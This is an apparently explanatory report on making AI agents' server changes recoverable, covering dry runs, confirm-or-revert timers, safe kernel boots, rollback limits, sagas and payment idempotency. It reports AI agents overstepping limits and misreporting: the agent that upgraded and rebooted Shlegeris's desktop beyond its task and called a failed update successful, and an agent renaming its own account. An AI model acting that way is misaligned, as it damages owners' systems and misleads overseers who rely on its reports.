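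The machine can change between the preview and the real command. If the agent previews an `rsync` copy at 10:00 and someone deletes a folder before the agent runs it at 10:20, the command will delete the backup of that folder too. Terraform can save a plan and later apply exactly that plan, and it rejects the plan if its own record of the resources has changed since. That record may not include a change someone made through the cloud company's website. OPENDEV similarly rejects an edit if the file has changed since the agent last read it. For most other commands, the agent can only shorten the gap, by previewing again immediately before acting.

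Many commands, including `rm` and `mv`, have no preview, and a script has one only if its author wrote it. Agents can sometimes improvise one. Running `sed` without `-i` prints the edited text and leaves the file unchanged, and `find` can list the files that match a deletion rule before the agent adds `-delete`. In the Codex accidents with `$HOME`, running `echo "$HOME"` as a separate command just before the deletion would probably have shown the user's real home directory. Running a complicated script on a staged copy of the files is a more reliable preview.

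A valid configuration can still lock the owner out. If the owner logs in as `anna` and the agent adds the line `AllowUsers deploy` to the SSH settings, `sshd -t` will find nothing wrong, but after SSH reloads, it will refuse any new login from `anna`. Changes to the firewall or network settings carry the same risk, so all these changes also need a timer that reverses them unless someone confirms that access still works.

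No study published since mid-2025 appears to have measured whether dry runs reduce agents' error rates. The nearest evidence is Althoubi's test of a simpler check, a program that examines shell commands for bad syntax, missing programs and nonexistent options before they run. It caught 95.8% of 7,944 deliberately broken commands and wrongly flagged 10% of 1,986 valid ones. But the test involved no agent doing a task, and broken commands usually fail harmlessly. The program would also have passed valid but destructive commands such as `rm -rf "$HOME"`, which deletes the user's home directory.

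Claude usually undid hidden damage when YoloFS listed the changed files after each command, which is some reason to expect that previews would help too. But a preview would not prevent the damage if it showed that `apt` was about to remove the database and the agent treated the removal as a normal part of the upgrade.

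## How can an agent change boot or network settings without cutting off access?

Snapshots and inverse commands help only while someone can still give the machine a command. If the shop's agent blocks SSH or installs a kernel that fails to start, the owner can't use the snapshot on the disk or the inverse command in the journal. The owner therefore needs either a repair mechanism that runs automatically or a second way into the machine, set up before the agent changes boot or network settings.

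### How a server starts

A Linux server goes through five stages when it starts:

1. The firmware, which is built into the motherboard, checks the hardware and loads the bootloader from the disk.
2. The bootloader, normally GRUB on Debian, picks a kernel from its menu and loads it into memory. GNU GRUB describes its job as loading the kernel and handing over control.
3. The kernel starts the processor, memory and basic devices.
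4. The initial filesystem, or initrd, gives the kernel the drivers it needs to read the main disk. GRUB loads it into memory with the kernel, because the kernel can't fetch drivers from a disk it can't yet read.
5. Systemd starts the services, including the network, the firewall, MariaDB and SSH.

SSH starts only in the last stage of booting. Over SSH, a wrong line in GRUB's menu, a missing disk driver and a dead power supply all look the same, because in each case the server doesn't respond.

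### What a remote login depends on

A server can start normally and still be unreachable. For the owner to log in, the server needs the expected network address and a working route for packets in both directions. The firewall must admit new connections to port 22, and the SSH service must be listening there and accept the owner's key, a file used instead of a password.

When an SSH connection fails, the error message helps narrow down the fault. "Permission denied" means that everything works except the account or key. "Connection refused" usually means that the machine is up but SSH is not running. No response could mean a wrong address, a broken route, a firewall that discards packets or a machine that never started. An agent can learn a lot about the fault this way and still have no way to fix it.

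### The desktop that Buck Shlegeris's agent upgraded

In 2024, an AI agent left a desktop computer belonging to Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, unable to boot. He had written a small harness that let Claude run shell commands on his laptop, and he asked it to log in to the desktop, whose network address he didn't know. He told The Register that he had expected it to find the machine and stop (quoted in Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence*). But according to the session log he posted as *agent_log.txt* (bshlgrs, 2024), his standing instructions were to "just continue rather than asking the user something" where possible, and Claude didn't need to ask before installing software.

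The agent found the desktop, logged in and received a notice that 227 updates were available. It checked the disk space, the processor load and whether anyone else was logged in, all of which had little bearing on whether the machine would boot after an upgrade. It concluded that upgrading was safe and began upgrading 268 packages, including the kernel.

While the upgrade was running, the agent wrote a message that contained a restart command and warned that it should be used only after the upgrade finished. The harness apparently ran the command immediately. The package manager had installed the new kernel's main file but had probably not yet built its initial filesystem. The desktop still restarted successfully because GRUB was still set to start the old kernel.

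The agent noticed this and tried to correct it by running `update-grub`, the standard command for rebuilding the boot menu. The output listed an initial filesystem for each of the two old kernels but none for the new one. The agent reported that the update had succeeded and restarted the machine, which did not respond again. The missing initial filesystem is the most likely cause, but this can't be confirmed from the log because the agent couldn't see the screen.

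Shlegeris was back at his laptop by then, but he wrote in a post quoted in Neowin's *Rogue AI goes Admin-mode, installs updates that the PC could never reboot* that he was "amused enough to just let it continue". The desktop was probably easy to repair in person. Both old kernels were still installed, and one had started the machine a few minutes earlier. Someone at the keyboard could most likely have chosen it from the boot menu, but the shop's server has nobody at the keyboard to do that.

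### Timers that undo a change

A confirm-or-revert timer undoes a change unless someone confirms in time that the machine still works. The timer runs on the machine, so it can undo the change even when nobody can log in.

Network engineers have used such timers for years on routers that run Junos, Juniper's operating system. With the `commit confirmed` command, the router applies a new configuration and returns to the previous one after ten minutes unless it receives a second commit. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* describes an equivalent for programs that an agent could use. The router also restores the old configuration if another program kills the session before the confirmation.

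An ordinary rollback command is no substitute for a confirmed commit. When an engineer suggested rolling back in a mailing-list discussion, *junos config commit question* (DeLong, 2022), Jay Hennigan replied that the command was useless if the first commit had already cut off access. Mike (2022), another engineer in the discussion, recalled typing mistakes that meant sending someone to a site hours away, and said confirmed commits had ended those trips.

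The timer can also undo a good change if nobody confirms it in time. One engineer on NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, keeps an egg timer by the keyboard as a reminder to confirm. An agent could forget too, for instance if the harness compacts the conversation during the wait. Losing the change is better than a lockout, but the agent may carry on as though it were still in place.

A Junos timer covers nearly all of the router's settings, apart from a separate "ephemeral" database that doesn't support confirmed commits. Linux spreads its settings over many programs, so each timer covers less.

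The `netplan try` command in Netplan, a tool that manages network settings on some Linux systems, applies new settings and reverts them if they aren't confirmed within 120 seconds (Axtens, *netplan-try*). According to the manual, some networks take over a minute to settle, so a much shorter timeout could reject a working change. The command cannot revert some custom settings for bridges and bonds, which combine several network connections (Launchpad, *'netplan try' feature in netplan 0.35*).

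`netplan try` has also failed to restore access. A user removed an address from a server, ran the command and lost SSH, which did not return after two minutes. Hershberger (2025), in *Try does not recover network*, found that netplan had restored the old files, but the program that controls the network had not applied them. Debian (2026) records a fix in April 2025 and another in May 2026 for a fault in the command under a newer version of Python. The manual still advises users to check that a revert happened. The shop's owner should test the timer by letting a harmless change expire before relying on it for a risky one.

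For firewall rules, the Linux script `iptables-apply` (Krafft and GW, 2006) saves the current rules, applies the new ones and displays the prompt "Can you establish NEW connections to the machine?" If the user doesn't answer yes within ten seconds, it restores the old rules. It handles only one version of the internet protocol at a time, so changing both IPv4 and IPv6 rules takes two runs. The script may also stop fail2ban, a program that blocks repeated login attempts, and restarts it only if the user confirms, so that protection may still be off after a revert.

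Ten seconds is short for an agent, which may need that long to produce its next command. In a harness like Shlegeris's, where the agent cannot type an answer into a running program, the script would reject every change. `netplan try` is easier for an agent to use because it also accepts confirmation as a signal, a short message from one program to another. The agent can send the signal through a new connection.

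### Why the open connection proves little

If an agent changes the firewall over SSH and its next command still works, new logins may still be blocked. Firewalls commonly have one rule that admits packets from existing connections and another that admits new connections. The Arch Linux wiki tells administrators working over SSH to add both before blocking everything else. If the agent adds only the first, its commands will keep working until the connection drops, and then nobody will be able to log in over SSH.

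An agent can misjudge a change to the SSH settings in the same way. If the agent allows only the account `deploy` to log in, a session that `anna` has already opened will normally continue, even though `anna` can no longer open a new one.

An agent's test login may not open a new connection, because some harnesses save time by sending every SSH command through one shared connection. The option `-S none` turns this sharing off. Logging in from the server to itself doesn't test outside access either, because those packets never cross the outside network and most firewalls let them through. The test has to come from another machine, preferably the owner's as well as the agent's, in case the new rules admit only one of them.

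### A firewall change with a five-minute timer

Suppose the agent is about to close every port on the shop's server except those for SSH and the website. It is working over SSH from another machine and has written the new firewall rules to a file.

| Time | Step | Command |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Save the current rules | `iptables-save > /root/old.rules` |
| 14:01 | Arm the timer | `systemd-run --unit=fw-revert --on-active=5min /usr/sbin/iptables-restore /root/old.rules` |
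| 14:02 | Apply the new rules | `iptables-restore /root/new.rules` |
| 14:03 | Load the shop's home page from outside | `curl https://shop.example/` |
| 14:04 | Cancel the timer through a new connection | `ssh -S none root@shop.example systemctl stop fw-revert.timer` |
| 14:05 | Save the new rules for the next restart | `netfilter-persistent save` |

The command at 14:04 both tests the new rules and confirms them. If they block SSH, the command never reaches the server, so the agent cannot cancel the timer even if it wrongly assumes that the rules work.

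In that case the agent should wait. The server restores the old rules at about 14:06, or up to a minute later because systemd groups timers together. The agent then logs in again, checks that the old rules are back and looks for the mistake before trying again. If the new rules also blocked the website, the shop will have been offline for about five minutes. A shorter timer would shorten the outage but leave less time for the test.

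The agent saves the new rules last so that an earlier restart restores the old ones. If the server restarts at 14:03, the timer disappears, but so do the unsaved rules. If the agent had saved the new rules at 14:02, the server would load them again after the restart, with no timer to undo a mistake. The table covers only IPv4, so IPv6 needs its own saved rules, timer and test.

As a fail-safe for firewall changes, scheduling a job that restores the saved rules is safer than scheduling one that deletes all rules, as some administrators do. Nethence's *Netfilter old school with IPTABLES* suggests clearing the rules every five minutes during remote testing. If the firewall drops packets by default, clearing the rules removes the exception for SSH and locks everyone out. If it accepts them by default, clearing the rules restores access but leaves the server without a firewall until someone reloads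 them.

### Trying a new kernel without committing to it

An ordinary timer cannot run on a machine that hasn't started, so a safeguard for the boot chain has to work through the bootloader.

| Safeguard | What it needs | What it does not revert |
|---|---|---|
| Retained old kernel | Someone who can use the boot menu | Programs, settings and data |
| One-time boot entry | A bootloader that can record that it has used the entry, and a way to restart a stuck machine | Programs, settings and data |
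| Boot counting | A bootloader that counts attempts, a test of success and a way to restart a stuck machine | Anything that the old and new entries share |
| Paired system partitions | Space for two complete systems and a suitable disk layout | Data that both systems use |

Debian normally keeps the old kernel when it installs a new one. La Vita è Bear's *Debian testing kernel update snafu* (2026) says the old kernel is usually removed only after the machine has restarted with the new one. It also reports a case in which GRUB sorted two version numbers wrongly and treated the older kernel as the newer. An agent should therefore check which kernel is running before it deletes any. Otherwise the shop's agent, which needs disk space, might delete the old kernel as unneeded.

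Choosing the old kernel at startup requires a visible boot menu. In *Ubuntu kernel upgrade borked my machine*, Holmes describes spending an hour and a half finding out that a new kernel had caused the problem, then increasing the menu's timeout from zero to five seconds.

An agent can use a one-time boot entry to try a new kernel without anyone at the boot menu. It leaves the old kernel as the default and runs `grub-reboot` to select the new one for the next start only. GNU GRUB's *next_entry* explains that GRUB clears this choice after using it. The agent makes the new kernel the default if it works; otherwise, the next restart brings back the old one.

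On some disks, GRUB cannot write to the file that holds the choice, so it cannot clear the choice and the new kernel stays the default. GNU GRUB's *grub-reboot* warns of this on software RAID, which combines several disks, and on LVM volumes. Delorme reported the problem in *grub-reboot changes boot default permanently on Lucid LTS* before the manual included that warning. On such a server, a faulty kernel would start again after every restart, so the agent should find out where the file is stored before using the command.

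Something also has to cause the second restart. The owner may be able to press a virtual power button on the hosting company's website. Linux can also restart automatically after a fatal kernel error if the administrator sets the `panic` option. That setting would probably have rescued Shlegeris's desktop if GRUB had selected the new kernel for one start only. However, a new kernel can start without an error and still lack the driver for the network hardware, which SecureDrop's *Troubleshooting Kernel Updates* tells administrators to check for. To recover from that fault, the agent can install a service beforehand that restarts the server after fifteen minutes unless someone logs in and cancels the restart. Combined with a one-time boot entry, this service works like a confirm-or-revert timer for the kernel.

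Boot counting allows several attempts to start a new kernel. In an example from systemd's *Automatic Boot Assessment*, the new kernel's menu entry has a name ending in `+3`, for three tries. The bootloader changes this to `+2-1` before the first attempt, then to `+1-2` and `+0-3` before the next two. After three failures, it ranks the entry below the others and starts an older one. If an attempt succeeds, systemd removes the counter.

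A server with no network could count as a success if the only test is that no service has failed. Systemd's example for a desktop computer is stricter and waits until a minute after a user has logged in and started a program. The shop could similarly require a login over SSH from another machine. A failed test doesn't cause a restart, so the administrator has to set that up separately. Malka shows how to do so on NixOS for a service that must be running.

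Debian's usual GRUB setup doesn't use systemd's counters, so the shop would have to change its bootloader or build its own counters. Systemd's setting also applies only to new menu entries (Borzenkov, 2025, *sd-boot and boot counting*), so turning it on after installing the kernel doesn't protect that kernel.

All three methods usually boot an old kernel but keep the current programs and settings. If the upgrade to Debian 13 leaves the wrong network name in the shop's configuration, that name will still be wrong under the old kernel. Paired system partitions avoid this by keeping two complete systems, A and B. While the server runs A, the updater writes the new version to B and sets the bootloader to try it. If B fails, the server returns to A with its old kernel, programs and settings. Many phones update this way. The order database is usually outside the pair, as it is with other systems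 that update as a unit. The shop's server has only one system partition, so it would have to be rebuilt to use this method.

### A way in that doesn't use the server's network

When no automatic method works, someone needs out-of-band access. On a rented virtual machine, this is usually a console on the hosting company's website, which shows the server's screen and accepts keyboard input even if the server's network is down. Many physical servers have a management controller, a small separate computer that can display the screen and switch the power. Some hosting companies also offer a rescue system, a temporary Linux that starts in place of the installed system and lets the owner repair the installed system's files.

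A console does not undo a bad change by itself. An engineer on NANOG describes a colleague who committed a bad configuration and quit. Another colleague then had to log in through an out-of-band console and roll it back, which required knowing which command to type. The shop should keep its rollback instructions somewhere other than the server, next to the password for the hosting company's website.

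Consoles often fail for simple reasons. An owner who always logs in over SSH with a key may never have set a password on the server, and a text console normally asks for one. The console may also show GRUB's menu but nothing afterwards, because the kernel is sending its messages elsewhere. The owner can find both problems by logging in through the console and restarting the server once before the upgrade, while SSH still works.

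### When to hand over to a person

An agent should leave boot and network settings alone if its task doesn't require changing them. Shlegeris's agent, for example, had completed its task once it had logged in. If the task does require such a change, the agent should still hand the change over to a person when no tested timer, boot safeguard or console would allow recovery from a mistake. Changes to the bootloader, disk partitions or disk encryption will often lack this protection, because a mistake there can stop the old kernel from booting as well as the new one.

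The agent should also stop after a result it cannot explain. When Shlegeris's desktop came back with the old kernel, the machine was working, and the agent could have left the problem for him. It should hand over its journal, the commands it proposes and a note of which kernel last worked.

An agent that postpones or refuses all risky maintenance leaves the server's known security flaws open. Of the 227 updates pending on Shlegeris's desktop, 179 were security updates, including fixes for a flaw in its printing software that could let an attacker run code remotely.

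Most updates don't require a restart, so the agent can install many of them and leave the kernel to a person. It should hold back the kernel package, or at least keep the old kernel as the default. Otherwise, the new one will start for the first time after the next power cut, with nobody watching. Updates to SSH, systemd and the network tools can also cut off access, so they need the same precautions as changes to the settings.

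For the kernel, the owner can compare the two risks. Suppose a restart has a 1% chance of making the server unreachable. If that happened at 21:00 on Friday, the shop would be closed for 60 hours, until the owner could get help on Monday morning. If it happened on Monday, the shop would be closed for one hour. Waiting saves 0.01 × 59 = 0.59 hours on average. Let *q* be the daily chance that someone breaks in through the unfixed flaw, and suppose a break-in would close the shop for 200 hours. Waiting two and a half days adds an average of 2.5 × 200 × *q* = 500*q* hours of closure, so waiting is worthwhile only if *q* is below about 1 in 850.

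A flaw that only someone with an account on the server can exploit is probably below that level, but one that attackers are already exploiting over the internet may be far above it. In that case, the owner should restart on Friday and pay for the hosting company's emergency support if necessary. With a tested console, the owner could repair the server within an hour on Friday too, and would have no reason to wait.

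## What can a rollback not undo?

A rollback restores only what the snapshot contains. It does not undo external effects, which are results outside the saved state, such as a payment, an email or a deletion on another company's server. After the rollback, the machine may no longer have a record of causing them.

### Forty orders after the snapshot

Suppose the shop's server takes a snapshot at 14:00, and the agent then starts tidying the product list while the shop stays open. Customers place forty orders in the next twenty minutes. At 14:20 the owner notices that the agent has deleted half the products, and restores the snapshot.

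The rollback restores the products but deletes the forty orders from the database. The payment company has already charged the forty customers, and they have confirmation emails. Nobody will pack their parcels, because the database has no record of their orders. The stock counts are also too high, so the shop may sell the same goods twice.

Before the restore, the owner should close the shop and take a second snapshot, because the damaged database is the only complete record of the forty orders. After the restore, the owner can copy the orders back from the second snapshot. On ZFS, rolling back to the 14:00 snapshot deletes any later ones, so the owner should first copy the second snapshot to another disk. If the missing products are the only damage, it is simpler to copy them back from the 14:00 snapshot than to restore the whole database.

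Without a second snapshot, the owner has to start by comparing the payment company's list of transactions since 14:00 with the shop's records.

| Payment company's record | Shop's record | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | Only a copy of the confirmation email | Re-enter the order under its original number, without charging the card again |
| Charge | Nothing that lists the goods | Ask the customer what they bought, or refund them |
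| Charge | An order from 13:59, marked unpaid | Mark it as paid |
| Refund | An older order, still marked as paid | Mark it as refunded, so that nobody refunds it twice |

The restored database will also reuse order numbers. If the last order before the snapshot was number 5,100, the lost orders were 5,101 to 5,140, and the next customer will be given 5,101. The owner should set the counter to 5,141 before reopening.

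### The output commit problem

Fault-tolerance researchers studied this problem long before agents existed. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, notes that a printer cannot unprint a character and a cash machine cannot take back the money it has dispensed. Once a system has sent a message to the outside world, it cannot safely return to a state in which it never sent the message. Before sending, it must therefore make sure that it can recover the state from which the message is sent, whatever fails later. This is called the output commit problem.

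The shop could meet this requirement by saving each order on a second machine before asking for payment, which would delay every order slightly. The system should also save each incoming message before processing it, because a customer may not resend a lost order.

A system can log each unpredictable event, such as the arrival of an order, and replay the events in sequence after a crash, so it doesn't need a full checkpoint before every message. An ordinary program then repeats its earlier run exactly, but an agent may not, because the model can respond differently to the same prompt. The harness would have to replay the model's recorded replies instead of requesting new ones.

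The survey deals with recovery from crashes, not mistakes. If the agent emails every customer the wrong prices at 14:10, the owner wants to return to 14:00, but any state saved then is inconsistent with the emails customers have since received. The owner can use a good log to find out who received them, but somebody still has to write to those customers.

Changing when the agent records an action doesn't solve the problem either. *Safe to Resume?* tested 96 tasks involving payments, messages or changes to outside resources, each interrupted between the action and the saving of its record. Recovery repeated or wrongly skipped an action in 90 tasks when the action came first and in 93 when the record came first. The interruptions came at the worst possible moment, so these figures don't predict how often accidents happen, but they show that an agent can't tell from its own records whether a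 payment went through. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that it can't tell from an error message either.

### Refunds, apologies and sagas

When an external effect can't be erased, a compensating action may offset it. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) developed this idea in *SAGAS* for databases in which long transactions delayed shorter ones. A saga replaces a long transaction with a sequence of short ones, so other work can run in between. The database guarantees that either every step succeeds or compensating transactions amend the completed steps.

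For one of the shop's orders, the steps might be *T*₁, reserve the goods; *T*₂, charge the card; and *T*₃, book the courier. The matching compensations are *C*₁, release the goods, and *C*₂, refund the card. If the courier booking fails, the sequence is

*T*₁, *T*₂, *C*₂, *C*₁.

Reversing an order returns the goods to the shop and the money to the customer, but the result isn't the same as if the order had never been placed. While the goods were reserved, another customer may have found them sold out and gone elsewhere. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference site for software designers, notes that reversing a bank transfer leaves two transfers on the record, even though the balance is restored. The first transfer might also have pushed the customer into an overdraft. For a letter sent in error, the site suggests calling the customer and asking them to ignore it, which helps only if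 they haven't already acted on the letter.

Waghmare and Sufi argue that an action's consequences are not necessarily limited just because a refund command exists. They put disclosure, such as emailing a customer list to a stranger, in their most severe class.

Compensation can also fail. The payment company might refuse the refund, or the agent might lack permission to issue it. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* advises making every compensating step safe to repeat, recording progress so the process can resume, and alerting a person if retries fail. arc42's *saga pattern* describes a timing fault in which a charge seems to have timed out but goes through after its refund, leaving the customer out of pocket. The agent should find out what happened to the charge before trying to refund it.

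Sometimes it is better not to compensate at all. In Microsoft's example, a customer has booked three flights but the hotel is full. Offering another hotel makes more sense than cancelling the flights, and the customer should decide. The shop's forty customers would probably also prefer their parcels to refunds.

Some agent systems generate compensating actions themselves. According to *POLAR*, SagaLLM writes them when it plans a job and runs them in reverse order if the job fails. A repair plan therefore exists before anything goes wrong, but if the model is wrong about what a step does, it may also write the wrong action to offset it.

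### GoEX and the idea of an undo button

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed an early way to undo language models' actions. They argued that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand. GoEX therefore runs the action, shows the person what happened and lets them reverse it where possible. It could, for example, save a local copy of an email before deleting it, in case the person wants it back.

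A sent email usually can't be undone, so Patil and colleagues suggest limiting the possible damage instead. A user might let the agent read mail but not send it, or accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but keep the agent away from their bank account. This is sensible. Even where an undo button exists, it works only if the person notices the mistake in time, and the shop's owner took twenty minutes to notice the missing products.

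### Planarian: snapshots plus compensating actions

*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines local snapshots with recorded compensating actions, so that an agent's files and a remote database can return to the same moment. It provides three operations to the agent, the harness and the user.

**Snapshot** waits for running commands to finish and freezes the sandbox. It saves the files with ZFS and the programs' memory with CRIU, then records how many requests the agent has sent to outside services.

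Rollback stops the sandbox, runs the compensating actions for all later requests in reverse order, and then restores the files and memory. It does not revert the agent's conversation, but adds a description of the restored state and of what happened last time, which should help the agent avoid repeating a failed attempt.

**Fork** starts a separate sandbox from a saved state, so that the agent can try an alternative without disturbing the original.

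Planarian passes the agent's requests through an intermediary program to prepare the compensating actions. If the agent changes a price in a remote database, this program saves the old row, makes the change and records which rows it affected, all in one transaction. Undoing the change means putting back the old values and deleting any added rows. The program blocks any request it can't make reversible in this way. The prototype handles only SQL, the standard language for database commands, so it could not refund a card payment.

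The paper's abstract reports an improvement in task quality of "up to 15×". That figure comes from a Mario game, in which an agent that could return to earlier points scored 15 times as much within 100 steps as one that couldn't. In Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft, it scored 1.4 times as much. The Mario game is close to the ideal case for saved positions because it sends the player back to the start after each death. Some of the gain didn't come from rollback, since taking snapshots without using them also raised the score, possibly by changing the game's timing.

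The overhead figures are more relevant to a server. Guo and colleagues recorded agents' commands and replayed them with and without Planarian. On nine system-administration tasks, saving the sandbox with Planarian after every command added 1% to the total time, compared with 20% for complete copies. On 16 software build and configuration tasks, Planarian added less than 3%, compared with 59%. On 50 database tasks, in which Planarian also made the remote changes reversible and rolled them back, it added 3%. Planarian does much of its saving while the agent waits for the model's next reply, so the percentages would probably be higher with a faster model.

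Planarian's main limitation for the shop is that it assumes nobody else changes the data the agent is using. Suppose the agent wrongly raises the stock of a mug from 10 to 50, and customers then buy three, leaving 47. Planarian would restore the old value of 10, although only seven mugs remain. Subtracting the 40 that the agent added would give the right answer, but somebody has to know that stock counts can be corrected this way.

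### When a restored agent pays twice

Many payment companies protect against repeated requests with an idempotency key, an identifier that the sender attaches to a payment. If the company receives the same key again, it returns the earlier result instead of charging the card again. This works for ordinary programs because they can send exactly the same request when they retry.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how restoring an agent can cause a duplicate payment. The agent makes up an identifier for a payment, transfers $500 to Bob and then crashes. The harness restores it to a point before the transfer. The agent tries again with a new identifier, so the bank treats this as a separate payment, and Bob receives $1,000 in total. In tests with Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B and connected to a simulated bank, all ten restores led to a duplicate payment, while ten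 runs without a restore produced none. Setting the model to choose its most likely output each time doesn't reliably prevent this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change the text.

A rollback can also bring back permissions that were already used. Suppose a manager gives the agent a single-use approval to delete one customer's data, and the agent deletes it. Restoring the agent to a point between the approval and the deletion makes the approval look unused. A service that checks only whether the approval is genuine will accept it again, even for a different customer. This happened in both of Zheng and colleagues' trials. When the service kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected every reuse.

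Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated actions or similar faults in all 12 of the agent frameworks and tools they surveyed, and none guaranteed that an external action would happen exactly once. These faults can be hard to see from inside the framework. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) tested CrewAI, a framework for building agents, whose documentation says that resuming from a checkpoint doesn't repeat completed work. The resumed run repeated a completed step, but CrewAI's final count was still correct, and the duplicate appeared only in a separate log of external effects. The shop's owner would therefore need to check the payment company's records for double charges.

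An agent can repeat its actions even when nothing has been restored. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied agents that write short programs to make several changes at once, such as filling a shopping cart and placing an order. If the program fails halfway, some changes have already taken effect, and the agent often rewrites the program and runs everything again. Among 143 such cases from recorded runs in a simulated set of apps, 30 recoveries did harm. Trofimov and Novikov estimate the rate at 24.6% after adjusting for how they chose the sample. Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated something, and the others deleted the user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. In all 30, the harm was still in place when the run ended. Most of the cases came from older models and one small recent one, so the best current models may do better.

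Zheng and colleagues propose a defence, ACRFence, that would log every irreversible action outside the agent's saved state. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new request with the log. If the request meant the same as an earlier one, ACRFence would return the recorded result without sending anything. If it differed in substance, for example by naming a different recipient, ACRFence would block it until the agent explicitly started a new branch of work. It would also warn the agent about approvals that had already been used. Zheng and colleagues had not built ACRFence when they published the paper. The comparison could be difficult, because a second $500 transfer to Bob might be a mistake or next month's rent.

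### Five ways a restore can go wrong

*Safe to Resume?* covers a wider range of faults. It examined LangGraph and CrewAI, which save a workflow's progress; Hermes and Cline, which save project files; and E2B, which saves a whole virtual machine. The tests covered 1,735 runs on shell, database and simulated household tasks, each restored to a randomly chosen checkpoint. The examples below come from the paper and include the share of runs in which each failure appeared.

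| Failure | Example | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint omits something | The agent's record says a settings file passed its checks, but the file has reverted to an unchecked template | 67.2% |
| Saved parts come from different moments | A record of passed tests returns with the program as it was before the repair | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | A restored mailing list includes someone who has left the company | 11.4% |
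| A repeated step turns out differently | A random selection of tests catches a fault the first time and misses it the second | 67.7% |
| The agent loses track of an external effect | The agent creates a second access key, and nobody cancels the first | 2.3% |

These percentages count hazards, meaning mismatches that could change a task's outcome. Most of them would not have caused an accident. The last figure is low because few of the test tasks affected outside services, and it would be higher for a shop that takes payments all day.

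Saving more of the machine prevents some of the failures. E2B had neither of the first two because it saves files and memory together, but it still had the other three. Only Hermes and Cline mixed parts from different moments, since they can restore the files and the conversation to different points.

A rollback can bring back a record of a permission that the owner has since withdrawn. Suppose the owner lets the agent issue refunds at 13:50 and withdraws that permission at 14:10. After a restore to 14:00, the agent's notes list refunds as permitted. The harness should check permissions when the agent acts, using a current list that the restore does not affect.

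*Safe to Resume?* also recommends saving exact values instead of words such as "now" and "current state", which appeared 222 and 178 times in the saved records. For example, "the price list as of 13:55" keeps its meaning after a restore. The saved plan should specify the procedure and the test for success, so the agent has less room to take a different path.

The agent's memory needs repair as well. Shah and Kathrotia say that a complete rollback must remove or mark the abandoned steps in the saved conversation and undo unfinished entries in long-term memory, or the agent may load them again later. The agent still needs to know what it changed outside the restored state. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated company couldn't find a colleague on the chat system, so it renamed its own account to match. Restoring the agent's state would have erased its memory of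 the change but left the account renamed. After any restore, the harness should give the agent a list of the external effects since the snapshot.

### Check first, send afterwards, and send once

External effects are easiest to deal with before they happen. Before the upgrade to Debian 13, the owner should close the shop, hold outgoing email in a queue and only then take the snapshot. The agent then does the upgrade, and someone places a test order in the payment company's test mode. If the test fails, the owner can restore the snapshot without losing an order or contradicting an email. Shah and Kathrotia cite evidence that holding external actions for validation reduced irreversible mistakes.

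If the test passes, the owner reopens the shop and releases the email. Microsoft calls such a step a pivot transaction, the point of no return in a saga. Restoring the old snapshot would erase every order placed after the shop reopens, so the owner should usually repair the live system instead.

Some external effects can happen in two stages. With many card payments, a shop can reserve the money when the customer orders and collect it when the parcel leaves. If a restore erases the order before the parcel leaves, the shop can cancel the reservation, and otherwise it will eventually expire. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that outside services work this way for agents by default, and that they accept an identifier for the whole task so that they can revert all its effects together. That would also help with the forty orders, but it depends on other companies rebuilding their services.

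Payments also need identifiers that stay the same when the agent retries, and the model shouldn't control them. In a small pilot by Trofimov and Novikov, with 17 cases and one local model, the model issued a new identifier when the harness flagged a repeated request, and the harm did not measurably fall.

Calculating the identifier from the request's contents only partly solves the problem. In Trofimov and Novikov's analysis, this would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. But in 30 cases it would also have matched changes that the task required, such as putting a product back into an emptied cart. Similarly, if a shop receives two identical orders for a mug, the second may be an accident, or the customer may be buying two gifts.

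The shop's software should create a random identifier when the customer presses "Buy", save it on another machine before contacting the payment company, and use it for every retry of that order. The order number is a poor substitute because, after the restore, the shop could reuse number 5,101 for a new customer. The payment company might then reject the new payment or return the earlier customer's result. If it returned the earlier result, the shop would send out goods that nobody had paid for.

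The harness should also refuse to send a payment that has no identifier, because the payment interface may not require one. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found a checkout system that required the identifier in its ordinary web interface but left it optional in the one for agents' tools. Payment companies may delete old identifiers, so after a long outage the agent should look up the payment before trying again. An identifier only prevents a second charge for the same order. If the agent has set the wrong price, the first charge will be wrong too, and someone has to catch the mistake before the shop reopens.

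## Do agents work better when they can roll back?

Rollback can repair damage without helping an agent finish its job. To find out whether it also helps agents succeed more often, researchers have to give the same agent the same tasks with and without rollback.

Agents may not work better when they can roll back, because a rollback discards good work along with bad and the agent may repeat its mistake. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier method, GA-Rollback, which inspects a run at intervals and returns to an earlier step if something looks unreliable. With DeepSeek-V3, its average success rate on three sets of tasks was 48%, compared with 63% for an agent with no recovery method. Newer systems have done better, partly because they control more carefully what the agent remembers after a rollback.

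### Returning the conversation and the machine to the same moment

At 10:20 the shop's agent writes a new settings file, `photos.conf`, for the nginx web server. At 10:30 the harness restores the machine to its state at 10:00, which removes the file. If the harness doesn't also roll back the conversation, the conversation still contains the command that created `photos.conf` and the message that the command succeeded. The agent therefore acts as if the file still exists. It may add a line to the main settings that loads the file, and then nginx will fail to start at the next restart, taking the shop offline.

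It is just as bad if the harness rewinds only the conversation. The file is still there, but the agent has no record of writing it, so it may redo the work on top of the first attempt.

Planarian deals with this by keeping the conversation and adding a description of the restored state. The harness can instead cut the conversation back to 10:00 too. That removes the false belief, but also whatever the agent learned between 10:00 and 10:30, so the agent needs a note about what it learned.

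### AgentRewind

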